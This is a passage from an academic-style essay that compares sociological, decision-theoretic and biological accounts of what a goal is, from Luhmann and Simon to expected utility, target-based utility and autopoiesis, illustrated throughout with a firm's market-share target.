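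By this division, the office thermostat seems to have no goal program. It is wired with two conditional programs: if the room falls to 18 degrees, start the boiler, and if it reaches 22, stop it. Nothing in the device refers to an effect it should bring about. In Luhmann's terms, the goal program belongs to whoever chose those two rules to keep the room warm. Many organisations work this way. A firm that wants 8.5 percent of a market may tell its branches to match any rival's price within a day, and the branch managers can follow the rule perfectly without knowing what it is for.

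### The temporal account, step by step

A goal in Luhmann's sense can be summarized as a distinction between present and future with a direction of change. This is a paraphrase, and his closest statements in *Die Paradoxie des Entscheidens* are mostly about decisions. A full account has to combine that essay with his 1968 book and his writings on steering, and some of the links between these texts are interpretation.

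Luhmann starts from the idea that a system which reproduces itself through its own operations exists only while an operation is taking place. An organisation made of decisions, for example, exists only in the decision that someone is now making. Its past and future do not exist at that moment, but it can use the present as a boundary between them. Luhmann even says that the present is only the difference between past and future.

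Luhmann needs this difference between present and future because the world at any given moment is as it is and contains no alternatives. People bring alternatives into it by asking what could be. They treat the future, unlike the past, as something they can still change. When they decide, they commit themselves towards the future, assuming that whether and how they decide will make a difference. Von Groddeck (2018), in *From defuturization to futurization and back again?*, similarly describes decisions as present operations that split past and future with the aim of affecting the future.

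The first step from a decision to a goal is to distinguish a present state from a future one. In January the firm has 7 percent of the market, and its directors picture it having 8.5 percent in December. The essay gives this step some direct support. Luhmann argues that every organisation operates in a world it cannot know, and starts with a decision that draws a distinction in that world. His first example of such a decision is setting a purpose. But this distinction marks off an area in which decisions can take place. Luhmann does not say that its two sides are a present state and a future one, so reading them that way goes beyond the text.

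Next, one side becomes the preferred one, which gives the distinction a direction. The preference has to come from the 1968 book, where a purpose picks out an effect as valuable enough to justify its causes. Luhmann also holds that every observation marks one side of a distinction and that further operations can start only from the marked side, but a side can be marked without being preferred. For example, a market analyst can distinguish 7 from 8.5 percent and mark 8.5 as her forecast without caring whether it comes true. No single passage connects this idea of purpose with the idea of marking, although the two fit together well enough.

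Adding a direction lets us distinguish the firm that rose to 8.5 percent from the one that fell to it. Only the first has moved toward the future side of the distinction its directors drew in January.

The firm then judges its actions by whether they narrow the gap, but the gap can narrow even when an action has done harm. Suppose the firm launches an advertising campaign in January and reaches 7.6 percent by June, so that the gap shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.9. Suppose also that a rival pulled out of Bosnia in March, and that this alone would have lifted the firm to 7.8 percent, leaving a gap of 0.7 points. The campaign, perhaps because it annoyed people, left the firm 0.2 points further from its goal than doing nothing would have.

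The useful comparison is between the gap that an action leaves and the gap that would have remained without it. Luhmann's remark that a decision presupposes that it makes a difference suggests this reading, but he doesn't spell out the measure there. The comparison also helps with goals of keeping things as they are. For a firm that has 8.5 percent and wants to hold it, the gap is between the future it prefers and the one in which a new competitor takes its customers. There is no gap between the firm's present and its preferred future, and Parsons's "directional change" doesn't fit this case either.

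Once the gap closes, the goal lapses or another one replaces it. In December the firm may drop the campaign or aim for 10 percent. Luhmann supports this claim only indirectly. He says that an organisation never progressively narrows its decisions towards a natural end, and that anything that did so would be a project, however complex and long-lasting. An organisation keeps making decisions after it meets a target, so the target can expire while the organisation continues. His point about serving different values in turn also suggests that another purpose will usually follow. The claim does not apply to a standing goal, such as never falling below 7 percent, because such a goal has no date on which it could lapse.

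Luhmann's account resembles the feedback loop because both compare an actual value with a wanted one. But the thermostat compares two values that exist at the same moment, a setting and a sensor reading, while the directors compare the present with a picture of December that they formed in January. The real December may be quite different. For example, a recession may have shrunk the Bosnian market so much that 8.5 percent of it is worth less than 7 percent was before.

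### Steering as the reduction of a difference

In the late 1980s Luhmann applied this way of thinking to governments. He did so in a chapter of his 1988 book on the economy, translated into English as "Limits of Steering", and made a similar case in *Politische Steuerung* (Luhmann 2020), a paper for political scientists that was later reprinted. In the paper he says that it makes little sense to ask whether anyone can steer a whole society or economy. The answer would certainly be no, but only because the question is badly put.

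*Notes on Niklas Luhmann's Opinion of Political Steering* (Huang 2019) describes Luhmann's alternative to theories of action, which treat steering as something a subject does to an object, as in "the government steers the economy". On Luhmann's view, steering generally means reducing a difference, and the system must have set that difference for itself. A ministry might compare an unemployment rate of 8 percent with a target of 5 percent and try to close the gap. Both figures are the ministry's own, so it could even close the gap by changing who counts as unemployed, without anyone finding work.

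The ministry would prefer to close the gap by changing the economy, but Luhmann was pessimistic about this. He thought each of society's large subsystems communicates through its own two-valued code. The code is paying or not paying in the economy, legal or illegal in law, and having power or not having it in politics. A law or a subsidy can disturb the economy, but the effect depends on how payments respond. Luhmann compared economic policy with the rain dance of the Hopi. He also remarked that anyone who puts a purpose into the world "must then play with the purpose against the world", and that this won't go well, or at least not as that person imagines.

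Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) quote this remark in *Politische Steuerung*, a lecture they gave on receiving a prize in Luhmann's memory, and say they had no reason to contradict it. They compare economic policy with a sailing regatta in which differently equipped boats try to hold an approximate course with unreliable compasses and in changing winds. Nobody can guarantee when a boat will arrive, and some may be wrecked, but they insist that a yacht with a professional crew is not a raft adrift on the open sea.

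Their case is mainly empirical. Some of the government programmes that their research groups studied achieved their aims, while others went off course or failed completely. During the stagflation of the 1970s, when high inflation and unemployment came together, some countries kept full employment with fairly stable prices and others did not. In earlier work on German health care, Mayntz had traced the resistance to reform less to a closed system than to organised groups able to fight it. Other studies found that financial incentives influenced firms' decisions much more when the government backed them with a campaign of persuasion. This difference is hard to explain if politics can only disturb the economy and never communicate with it.

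Mayntz and Scharpf accept that national governments have less control over their economies than they did a few decades earlier, but they blame political decisions for this, above all the removal of controls on moving capital across borders. They also caution that the policies that worked differed too much from country to country to show a general ability to steer an economy. One could treat the good results as chance variation, as Luhmann did, or look for the conditions that produced them.

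This evidence counts against the claim that governments cannot deliberately change an economy, which people often attributed to Luhmann and which he never denied. It does much less to weaken his idea of steering as the reduction of a self-set difference. A government that brings unemployment down from 8 percent to 5 has reduced such a difference and also changed the economy.

### What the function of purposes leaves unexplained

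Mayntz made a more fundamental criticism earlier, in her 1971 review of Luhmann's book on purposes. She accepts that purposes reduce complexity, but notes that this follows almost automatically from how Luhmann defines systems and functions, and that the thesis gains empirical content only when he shows in detail how purposes do it. She objects that the general function of purposes for systems cannot explain why a particular system has the purpose it has.

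Luhmann's method is to look for *functional equivalents*, different solutions to the same problem. Setting purposes is only one way to reduce complexity, and his book lists five more basic strategies that also do so. The firm, for instance, might simplify its world by adopting the target of 8.5 percent, by copying whatever the market leader does, or by leaving Bosnia. These are equivalent as ways of reducing complexity, but they have very different consequences for the firm's employees in Bosnia.

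Mayntz argues that the differences between solutions are more interesting than what the solutions have in common, because the differences decide which one an organisation adopts. Hardly any problem is more abstract than complexity, and the more abstract a problem is, the more things count as solutions to it and the more of their differences are overlooked.

Luhmann's answer was that research should turn from predicting and explaining what happens to discovering what else would have been possible. Mayntz replies that one can ask why one of those possibilities became real without being captive to outdated causal thinking. She again looks for an explanation in what individuals do, and suggests that the concept of a role might connect their purposes with those of the organisation. She also doubts that systems theory and the functional method have to go together, and thinks a systems theorist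 could and should ask how purposes come about.

She concedes that her objection, that one method excludes the questions of another, is almost banal. Luhmann set out to explain the function of purposes, and their origin is irrelevant to that. But the objection matters for a definition of goals, because we could know what all goals do for a system without knowing what this firm's goal is, or why the directors chose 8.5 percent and not 9.

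Luhmann's late essay gives a partial answer. He says that in practice organisations start from the results of earlier decisions, above all the goals they have already set, and from the staff they happen to have. So the 8.5 percent may come from last year's plan, which came from the lease on the warehouse. This is a kind of history of the goal, and it doesn't rely on what the system needs to survive. But it doesn't explain why the directors signed the lease when they could have gone to Croatia, and Mayntz would presumably say that one has to ask them.

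### The dispute over system rationality

The second half of the book's title, *Systemrationalität* (system rationality), refers to how well a system copes with a world too complex for it. Setting purposes is only one way of coping. Luhmann wanted to set this standard beside the rationality of actions, by which an organisation would be rational if all its decisions served its top purpose. But a firm could reach 8.5 percent by the most efficient means available and go bankrupt because it neglected everything else. It could also get by for decades without a clear purpose.

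Mayntz suspects that Luhmann deliberately gave this standard no content. She argues that because he no longer believed in true purposes, he stopped considering their content and kept only a formal idea of rationality that would fit any content. He justified choosing complexity as the ultimate problem by saying that the functional method increases the capacity of human consciousness to deal with complexity. Mayntz finds the circularity of this argument fascinating but thinks it doesn't adequately justify the choice.

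Kühl gives the example of an organisation that builds prison camps for dissidents, which can be highly rational in its choice of means. The concept of system rationality does not help to criticise it, because the camp administration may also be very good at simplifying its environment and keeping itself going. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who debated with Luhmann in a joint book of 1971, made a similar objection. He thought that systems theory turned questions about how people ought to live, which they should settle by argument, into technical questions about keeping systems stable. Luhmann could answer that he was describing what purposes do, not recommending them. That answer is fair as long as "rational" does not imply approval, though it is difficult to use the word without implying some.

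In *Social Systems*, Luhmann set a more demanding standard, by which a system is rational to the extent that it takes its effects on the environment into account by watching how they come back to it. A firm that ruins its competitors with price cuts, for example, should take into account angry customers and new competition laws. This standard is hard to reconcile with his 1968 account, in which a purpose helps because it lets people disregard side effects. A firm that watched for all side effects would lose the simplification it set the purpose to get. Presumably it has to check for them from time to time, though Luhmann does not say in his definition how often.

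By the time of the late essay, Luhmann had become even more sceptical. He described the classical idea that one reaches correct decisions by rationally weighing ends and means as being in full dissolution, and he drew on the Swedish organisation researcher Nils Brunsson to explain one of its practical drawbacks. Making a decision more rational means repeatedly breaking it into smaller decisions. People who take part in this process know that the result could have been different at hundreds of points, and they are seldom eager to carry it out. A sales team may do more with a target of 8.5 percent that nobody examined very closely than with one that committees discussed for six months.

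## Decision theory: goals as preferences and utilities

Luhmann doubted that people act on a fixed, transitive order of values. Decision theorists work out what follows if someone has such an order. They don't use the concept of a goal, so anyone who wants a decision-theoretic definition of a goal has to build it from preferences.

### The axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences over *lotteries*, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A price cut that gives the firm in Bosnia an even chance of a 7 or an 11 percent market share is a lottery. A contract that guarantees 8.5 percent is also a lottery, with one outcome that is certain.

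L ≽ M means the chooser likes L at least as much as M, and L ~ M means she is indifferent between them. The expression pL + (1 − p)N is a lottery that leads to L with probability p and otherwise to N. There are four axioms.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chooser can compare any two lotteries | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | Rankings of pairs fit together into one order | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
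| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged | L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any p above 0 |

Each axiom excludes something people do. A director violates completeness if she cannot say whether she would rather have 8 percent with a healthy margin or 8.5 percent at a loss, and isn't indifferent between them. A board violates continuity if it refuses any risk of bankruptcy, however small the risk and whatever the gain.

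Independence has caused the most trouble. Suppose the directors prefer 8.5 percent for certain to an 80 percent chance of 11, where failure leaves them with 7. They also prefer a 20 percent chance of 11 to a 25 percent chance of 8.5, again with 7 otherwise. Each preference looks reasonable, but the second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a 75 percent chance of 7, so independence requires the same ranking in both cases. Many people choose this way in experiments, a pattern economists call the common ratio effect.

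### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that someone's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of p_i × u(x_i), where p_i is the probability of outcome x_i.

To see the main idea of the proof, suppose there is a best outcome and a worst one, say 11 and 7 percent. By continuity, the directors are indifferent between 8.5 for certain and some gamble between 11 and 7. Suppose that gamble gives 11 with probability 0.6, and set u(7) = 0, u(8.5) = 0.6 and u(11) = 1. By independence, replacing 8.5 with this gamble in any lottery leaves the lottery equally good. An even chance of 8.5 or 11, for example, becomes a chance of 11 equal to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, with 7 otherwise. Replacing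 every outcome in this way turns each lottery into a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The directors prefer the lottery with the larger chance of the best outcome, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Any function v = a × u + b, with a greater than zero, represents the same preferences. With a = 50 and b = 100, the three shares get utilities of 100, 130 and 150, and the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero point and the size of a degree in the same way. It is therefore meaningless to say that 11 percent has twice the utility of some other share. Ratios of utility differences, however, are the same on both scales. The step from 7 to 8.5 is one and a half times as large as the step from 8.5 to 11.

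Other transformations can change the preferences, even if they keep the outcomes in order. Squaring the original numbers, for example, gives 0, 0.36 and 1. The directors would still prefer 11 to 8.5 and 8.5 to 7. But an even chance of 7 or 11 scores 0.5 on both scales, so they would now prefer it to 8.5 for certain, whereas with the original numbers they preferred 8.5 for certain.

All this assumes that the decision-maker has probabilities to work with. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, reserves "risk" for choices in which the decision-maker knows the relevant probabilities, or may as well act as if she did. Often she doesn't know them. For example, nobody can tell the directors how probable it is that a rival will leave Bosnia.

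The statistician Leonard Savage dealt with this case in 1954. He started from preferences over *acts*, where an act yields an outcome in each possible state of the world. Thoma gives the example of someone deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. Moving aboard leads to storm damage if the boat is unseaworthy and no damage if it is seaworthy, while staying in her home town leads to life as usual in both states.

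Savage proved that if a chooser's preferences over acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities for the states, which are her degrees of belief, and a utility function for the outcomes, again unique up to scale and zero point. For instance, if the directors prefer a bonus paid if the rival leaves to the same bonus paid if it stays, they think the rival is more likely to leave than to stay.

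### Looking for the goal

A decision problem of this kind contains acts, states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities, none of which is a goal. Herbert Simon, from whom Luhmann borrowed the idea of a decision premise, gives a similar list in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955): the available alternatives, the ones the chooser actually considers, the possible outcomes, their pay-offs, and the information that connects alternatives with outcomes. The phrase "goal attainment" appears only to explain "pay-offs", alongside "satisfactions".

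If the goal is the top of the ranking, the firm's goal is a market share of 100 percent, which nobody in the Sarajevo office is trying to achieve. Traditional economists assumed instead that people look for the highest point they can *attain*, but then the goal depends on what is available. If the directors can have 8 or 8.5 percent, their goal is 8.5, and if 9 becomes available, their goal becomes 9, although their preferences have not changed. Where every option is a gamble, the best available option is a gamble too. The directors attain it as soon as they choose it in January, whatever share they have in December, so they cannot choose correctly and still miss their goal.

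A threshold does better on this point. Let the utility of a market share be 1 if it is at least 8.5 percent and 0 if it is lower. The expected utility of an option is then the probability that the share reaches 8.5 percent. Suppose option A gives the firm 8.5 percent for certain and option B gives it an even chance of 7 or 11 percent.

| Utility function | Option A | Option B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
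| Threshold at 8.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |
| Linear (utility equals share) | 8.5 | 9 | B |
| Threshold at 10 | 0 | 0.5 | B |

Values can be compared only within a row, because each function has its own scale. Directors with a linear utility function prefer B because its expected share is 9 percent, even though B never yields 9. Directors with a threshold at 8.5 could still choose B if A were unavailable, but they would miss the threshold half the time.

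But a threshold is a crude set of preferences. These directors are indifferent between 8.5 and 11 percent, and find 8.4 percent as bad as losing every customer. They would give up a guaranteed 8.4 percent for a one-in-ten chance of 8.5 percent and nothing otherwise. Hardly any board has such preferences, though a manager whose whole bonus depends on reaching 8.5 percent might.

It is also difficult to infer a threshold from a choice. The directors in the proof, for whom 8.5 percent had a utility of 0.6, would choose A as well, since B gives them only 0.5. They may simply be cautious and have no threshold at 8.5 percent.

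### Simon's aspiration levels

Simon thought there was no evidence that people do the calculations that expected utility requires when their choices are at all complex. He proposed a simpler procedure in which outcomes are either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A man selling his house might regard 15,000 dollars as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon called this boundary the *aspiration level*, a term from psychology. When offers come one after another, the seller takes the first satisfactory one.

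One objection is that any sensible seller would prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000. Simon replied that the seller may never face that choice, because he may have to accept or refuse each offer before he gets the next. The two-valued scale may also approximate a finer one well enough if each extra dollar matters less than the last.

Simon's chooser looks for an option whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory, unlike someone who maximises the chance of reaching a threshold. Both would choose option A. But if the only options were B and a campaign with a 70 percent chance of reaching 8.5, the maximiser would choose the campaign, while Simon's chooser would not yet have found a satisfactory option.

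The chooser can then lower his aspiration level or look for more alternatives. Simon suggests as a "vague principle" that the level rises when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. More persistent choosers widen the search before they lower the level. Simon gave students and friends a business problem in which one alternative promised either a very large profit or ruin, and they could not compute the odds. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the given alternatives and tried to invent safer ones.

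This can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. When he looked for a clearly won position instead of the best move, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions.

Aspiration levels also let people choose without a complete ranking. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a level for each and accept a job that meets all of them. The directors could likewise insist on a market share of at least 8 percent and a margin of at least 5 percent, without deciding how much margin a point of share is worth. Luhmann's doubts about fixed orders of value don't count against this kind of procedure, because it doesn't require one.

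Of the three candidates, the aspiration level comes closest to the ordinary idea of a goal. It specifies a result that one can miss, guides the search for means, and determines when the search should stop. But Simon complicates this in his appendix, where he works out the acceptance price that a seller should set each day to get the highest expected price. It equals the price she can expect if she doesn't sell that day and sets her later acceptance prices optimally. For example, if tomorrow is the last day, when she will have to take whatever she is offered, and she expects an average offer of 14,000 dollars, she should accept anything above 14,000 today.

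This seller wants as much money as possible, and her acceptance level of 14,000 follows from that goal and her expectations about tomorrow. A neighbour who would be content with 14,000 might accept and refuse the same offers. The two might still behave alike if they heard that richer buyers were coming, since she would raise her price and he, on Simon's principle, might raise his aspirations. Simon points out that calculating the best price requires virtually complete information about future offers, so most real sellers are probably more like the neighbour.

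### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

The threshold function treated the target as known. Now suppose that the firm needs a market share large enough to pay for its warehouse in Sarajevo, and the landlord hasn't announced next year's rent. The directors have a target, T, but don't know its value.

Let X be the market share that an option will produce, and let U(x) be the probability that a share of x is enough, that is, P(T ≤ x). If T is statistically independent of X, the probability of meeting the target is

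P(X ≥ T) = Σ P(X = x) × P(T ≤ x) = Σ P(X = x) × U(x),

where the sums run over all possible shares x. The last expression is the expected value of U. Directors who maximise their chance of meeting the uncertain target therefore maximise expected utility, with U as the utility function.

Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, showed that one can also derive a target from a utility function. Any bounded utility function that rises with market share can be rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because its scale and zero point are arbitrary. Given a mild continuity condition, it is then a cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a random quantity is no greater than x. A random quantity T with this distribution exists and can be chosen to be independent of the lotteries. The rescaled utility of x is the probability that x meets the target T. In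 *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, Bordley and LiCalzi (2000) extended the result to Savage's theory.

Rescaled to run from 0 at 7 percent to 1 at 11 percent, the linear directors' utility function is U(x) = (x − 7)/4. This is also the distribution function of a target that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 7 and 11. Option A meets that target with probability (8.5 − 7)/4 = 0.375. Option B meets it half the time, because 11 is always enough and 7 practically never is. The threshold at 8.5 is the special case in which the target is certain. More generally, if the target is sure to lie above 7 and no higher than 11, B meets it with probability 0.5, so the directors should choose A whenever they think 8.5 is more likely than not to be enough.

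The shape of the utility function can also be interpreted in terms of targets. In the usual account, a function that flattens out as shares rise represents risk aversion, but here it means that low targets are the most likely. Castagnoli and Li Calzi think this explains risk aversion, which the usual account only describes. If the target is most likely to be close to what one already has, the function is S-shaped, the shape that psychologists associate with reference points.

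### What the target result shows about goals

The derivation shows that ranking outcomes and aiming at a target are formally compatible, as long as the utility function is bounded and the target is independent. Describing preferences in terms of targets can also show a difference that utility functions do not. Suppose the sales director gives a share of 8.5 percent a value of 0.8 and the finance director gives it 0.4. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that these numbers could be two opinions about whether 8.5 percent is enough for the firm, or they could reflect two personal targets. If the directors share a target, they have a factual disagreement, which they can discuss and perhaps settle by averaging to 0.6. If each has a separate target and the firm must satisfy both, the probability of doing so is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, assuming the targets are independent.

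The theorem guarantees that a suitable T exists mathematically, but it does not follow that everyone who maximises expected utility has a goal in the form of a target. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest three things T might be in real life: what the chooser would get by walking away from the decision, a minimum that she knows only imperfectly, or what she thinks someone in her position can fairly expect. They admit that none completely convinces them.

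Bordley and LiCalzi's construction of the target, T, is another reason for caution. They define T on a set of possibilities that shares no element with the states of the world in the decision problem. This makes T independent of every option, but it also means that the firm may never learn from events in Bosnia whether it met T. An actual target, like the share that covers the rent, eventually becomes known.

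The constructed target also depends on which outcomes are included. Suppose the linear directors discover that a share of 15 percent is possible. Rescaling their utility function to run from 7 to 15 halves its slope, so the probability that 8.5 meets the target falls from 0.375 to 0.1875. For option B it falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Their preferences between the old options haven't changed, so they still prefer B, but their supposed target now extends to 15 percent. By contrast, the share needed to pay for a warehouse would stay the same if someone thought of another possible outcome.

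The equivalence fails when the target is not independent of the outcomes. Suppose the firm's owners will demand a market share of 8.5 percent if a rival stays in Bosnia and 10 percent if it leaves, and both are equally likely. One campaign would produce a share of 9 percent if the rival stays and 8 percent if it leaves. Another would produce 8 percent if the rival stays and 9 percent if it leaves. Each gives an even chance of 8 or 9 percent, so any utility function over market shares ranks them equally. Yet the first campaign has an even chance of meeting the target, while the second cannot meet it in either case.

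Bordley and LiCalzi discuss a similar case, in which an investor needs a higher return when inflation is high. A utility theorist can handle this by letting the utility of an outcome depend on the state of the world, but Bordley and LiCalzi think people find it easier to set a separate target for each state. Targets that come from rents, owners or inflation are usually connected with other things that affect the result, so the equivalence tends to fail just where there is good reason to think the target is real.

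### Preferences in the mind or in behaviour

Where the equivalence holds, Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that no one can tell whether an agent who obeys Savage's axioms is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting a target. They regard the choice between the two descriptions as a matter of convenience. Whether there is a further fact about which one the agent is maximising depends on what preferences are.

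Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, distinguish two views of preferences and beliefs. *Behaviourists* treat them as only constructs that redescribe how people behave. *Mentalists* treat them as real phenomena that explain the behaviour, with the same standing as unobservable things like electrons in physics. Behaviourism has largely disappeared from psychology but remains influential in economics. Economists often speak of "revealed preference", meaning the ranking that fits a person's choices.

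Dietrich and List's main opponents are Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, economists who argued for "mindless economics" in 2008. According to Dietrich and List, Gul and Pesendorfer hold that only choices count as evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. By that standard, the difference between the directors who maximise utility and the directors who pursue an uncertain target does not matter to economics.

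Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with what the theory is about. Archaeologists study broken pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. An economist could use only choices as evidence and still believe that they are evidence of something in the chooser's mind, as the word "revealed" suggests.

Their positive argument relies on a rule they find in the other sciences: we should provisionally accept whatever our best theories require to exist, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. The best economic theories of choice require relations or functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. They argue that playing that role is at least a good sign that something is a mental state.

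They support this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes large apples takes the medium one when offered a large, a medium and a small one, because taking the largest would be rude. When the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices, since he first takes the medium apple over the small one and then the small one over the medium. He might be following a rule of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or ranking combinations of apples and situations. These explanations can all fit the same choices, but they differ in what they imply about his thoughts, what he would sincerely tell us, and perhaps what he would do on other occasions.

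This example seems stronger than the general argument, for which the target result is a problem. Utility theory requires a utility function, and the target version requires a random target. If both are equally good theories of the same choices, we can't decide which of the two to believe in by accepting what our best theories require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledges a related gap in Savage's theorem. Someone's preferences over acts could satisfy all of Savage's axioms even if the derived probabilities and utilities had little to do with her actual beliefs and desires. *Notes to Decision Theory* nevertheless suggests that the best explanation of why the representation fits is that these probabilities and utilities are her beliefs and desires.

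*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, a reply to Dietrich and List, denies that there is a sharp line between mentalist and behavioural positions. It argues that if a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, hypotheses about mental states reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whom Dietrich and List cite, favours mentalism when decision theory is used to explain choices and behaviourism when it is used to prescribe them.

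In the directors' case, at least, we can look for a difference when the landlord announces the rent. Directors who were trying to cover it will learn their target, and their smooth utility function should become a threshold at the required share. Directors who valued market share itself along the same curve have no reason to change. Asking them beforehand or reading the minutes of their meetings might also help. A behaviourist can accept the rent test because it compares choices made at different times, but would have to say that before the announcement the two boards differed only in what they were disposed to choose after it.

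## Living systems: goals as conditions of continued existence

Someone set the thermostat to 20 °C, and the firm in Bosnia needed a certain market share because it had signed a lease. Decision theory starts from the chooser's preferences and doesn't try to explain them. Nobody sets targets for a bacterium, yet sugar seems to be good for it and strong acid bad for it. Some biologists and philosophers explain this by saying that a living thing's goals come from its need to keep itself in existence.

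### From precariousness to norms

The argument has four steps, and the bacterium can illustrate each of them.

1. *The bacterium would fall apart without its own activity.* Its proteins wear out and its membrane leaks, so it has to keep making new parts.
2. *What it does therefore affects whether it exists.* If it swims towards sugar it can go on rebuilding itself, and if it doesn't it may starve.
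3. *Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the bacterium itself.* Starvation is bad for it even if nobody else cares.
4. *Meeting these conditions is its most basic goal.* Swimming and making enzymes are means to this.

Philosophers call a system *precarious* if it would fall apart without its own activity. The argument derives *norms*, which are standards by which things can go well or badly, from this precariousness.

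Unlike most machines, living things are precarious. Bich (2024), a philosopher of biology, notes that living systems consist of soft components that constantly degrade. A thermostat can lie in a drawer for a year and still work. This contrast holds for active cells but not for every stage of life, since a spore of *Bacillus subtilis* can also survive for years while doing almost nothing.

The step from what affects the bacterium's existence to what is good or bad for it is controversial, but there are good reasons to take it. If the office cools to 9 degrees, that is bad for the people working there, but the thermostat carries on as before. If the bacterium runs out of sugar, it dies. An observer can decide that 9 degrees is too cold, but the amount of energy a cell needs to stay in one piece doesn't depend on any observer. Using continued existence as the standard also allows for failure,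 since a starving bacterium still needs sugar.

But a candle flame also depends on its own activity, because its heat melts the wax and turns it into the vapour that the flame burns. Hardly anyone thinks a draught is bad for the flame itself. Defenders of the argument can accept that a draught is bad for the flame, or they can require something more than self-maintenance.

### An identity to keep up

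In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) trace the argument back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that an organism is both cause and effect of itself, because each part exists through the others and for their sake. A tree's leaves, for example, feed the branches that grow them. Kant also thought that people cannot help seeing purposes in organisms but cannot know whether those purposes are really there, whereas Weber and Varela think they are.

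The view that a living system's goals are the conditions of its continued existence draws partly on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who considered metabolism the defining quality of life. A bacterium constantly takes in matter and gives it off, so it can stay the same bacterium only by changing what it consists of. If the exchange stopped for good, the bacterium would die even though its matter stayed the same.

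A flame also keeps going by burning new matter, so metabolism in this broad sense does not exclude it. The theory of autopoiesis does, because the components that a system produces must include its own boundary. The bacterium's enzymes make its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. A flame has nothing like this. (When Varela and Maturana first published the theory in the early 1970s, they denied that living systems have purposes.)

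Weber and Varela attribute two purposes to every living system. The basic one is to maintain its own identity. The second, which follows from the first, is to give meaning to things around it according to how they affect that identity. They quote an earlier essay in which Varela argues that sucrose is food only when a bacterium swims towards it and uses it to keep itself going. In a world without bacteria, sucrose would have the same chemistry but would not be food.

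On this account, *E. coli* fairly clearly misses its goal when it swims to a compound it cannot digest. The swimming works as usual, but the compound isn't food because the cell's metabolism cannot use it.

The goal is for a particular kind of thing to continue, not simply to last as long as possible. Weber and Varela quote Jonas's remark that if permanence were what mattered, life should never have started. He was presumably thinking of things like stones, which outlast any organism.

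Weber and Varela claim more than the argument needs when they say that anything that produces itself therefore has sensation and agency. They rely on Jonas's view that we understand purpose from our own case. On this view, because we want to go on living, we can recognise the same struggle in bacteria that swim away from a harmful chemical. The appearance of struggle is weak evidence, since a torpedo turning towards a ship also looks as if it is struggling to get there. Starvation can be bad for a bacterium even if the bacterium feels nothing.

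Their account is also less clear about larger organisms. They deny that a multicellular animal is itself a higher-order autopoietic system, and say that it gets its autonomy from its nervous system. It is unclear what they should say about an oak, which has no nervous system.

### Better and worse

In 2005 the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone could not support purposes of this kind, because a cell either produces itself or it doesn't. Autopoiesis therefore distinguishes life from death but not a good situation from a bad one.

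Suppose a bacterium dies when its energy reserve falls below 20 units. One bacterium has 50 units and is losing 5 a minute, so it will reach the limit in six minutes unless something changes. Another has 30 units but is gaining 5 a minute. Both are producing their own components, so by the standard of autopoiesis they are doing equally well.

Di Paolo added a requirement that he called *adaptivity*. An adaptive system can detect, at least in some circumstances, whether it is moving towards or away from the limits within which it can survive. If it is approaching them, it acts to slow or reverse the movement. By this standard, the first bacterium is in trouble well before it dies, and needs to do something different.

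The swimming of *E. coli* is a good but imperfect example. The cell responds to whether conditions are improving, but it mostly compares chemical concentrations outside itself, which are only a rough guide to its own energy reserve.

Adaptivity excludes the flame, which burns in much the same way whether the candle is new or nearly finished. It also brings the argument closer to the feedback theories, and Di Paolo drew on Ashby's work on essential variables. But Ashby chose the limits for the needles of his homeostat, and the machine still existed when they strayed further. A bacterium's need for energy is set by what keeps it alive, so once its reserve runs out, the bacterium that was regulating it no longer exists.

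A critic could conclude that regulation gives the bacterium a goal and precariousness only determines which goal it has. This would still be important, because feedback theories take the reference value as given.

### Constraints that maintain each other

In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) define the goal of a living system as the conditions of its own existence, insofar as its activity helps bring them about. For example, the heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body in turn maintains the heart. A knife's function is different because cutting does not help maintain the knife.

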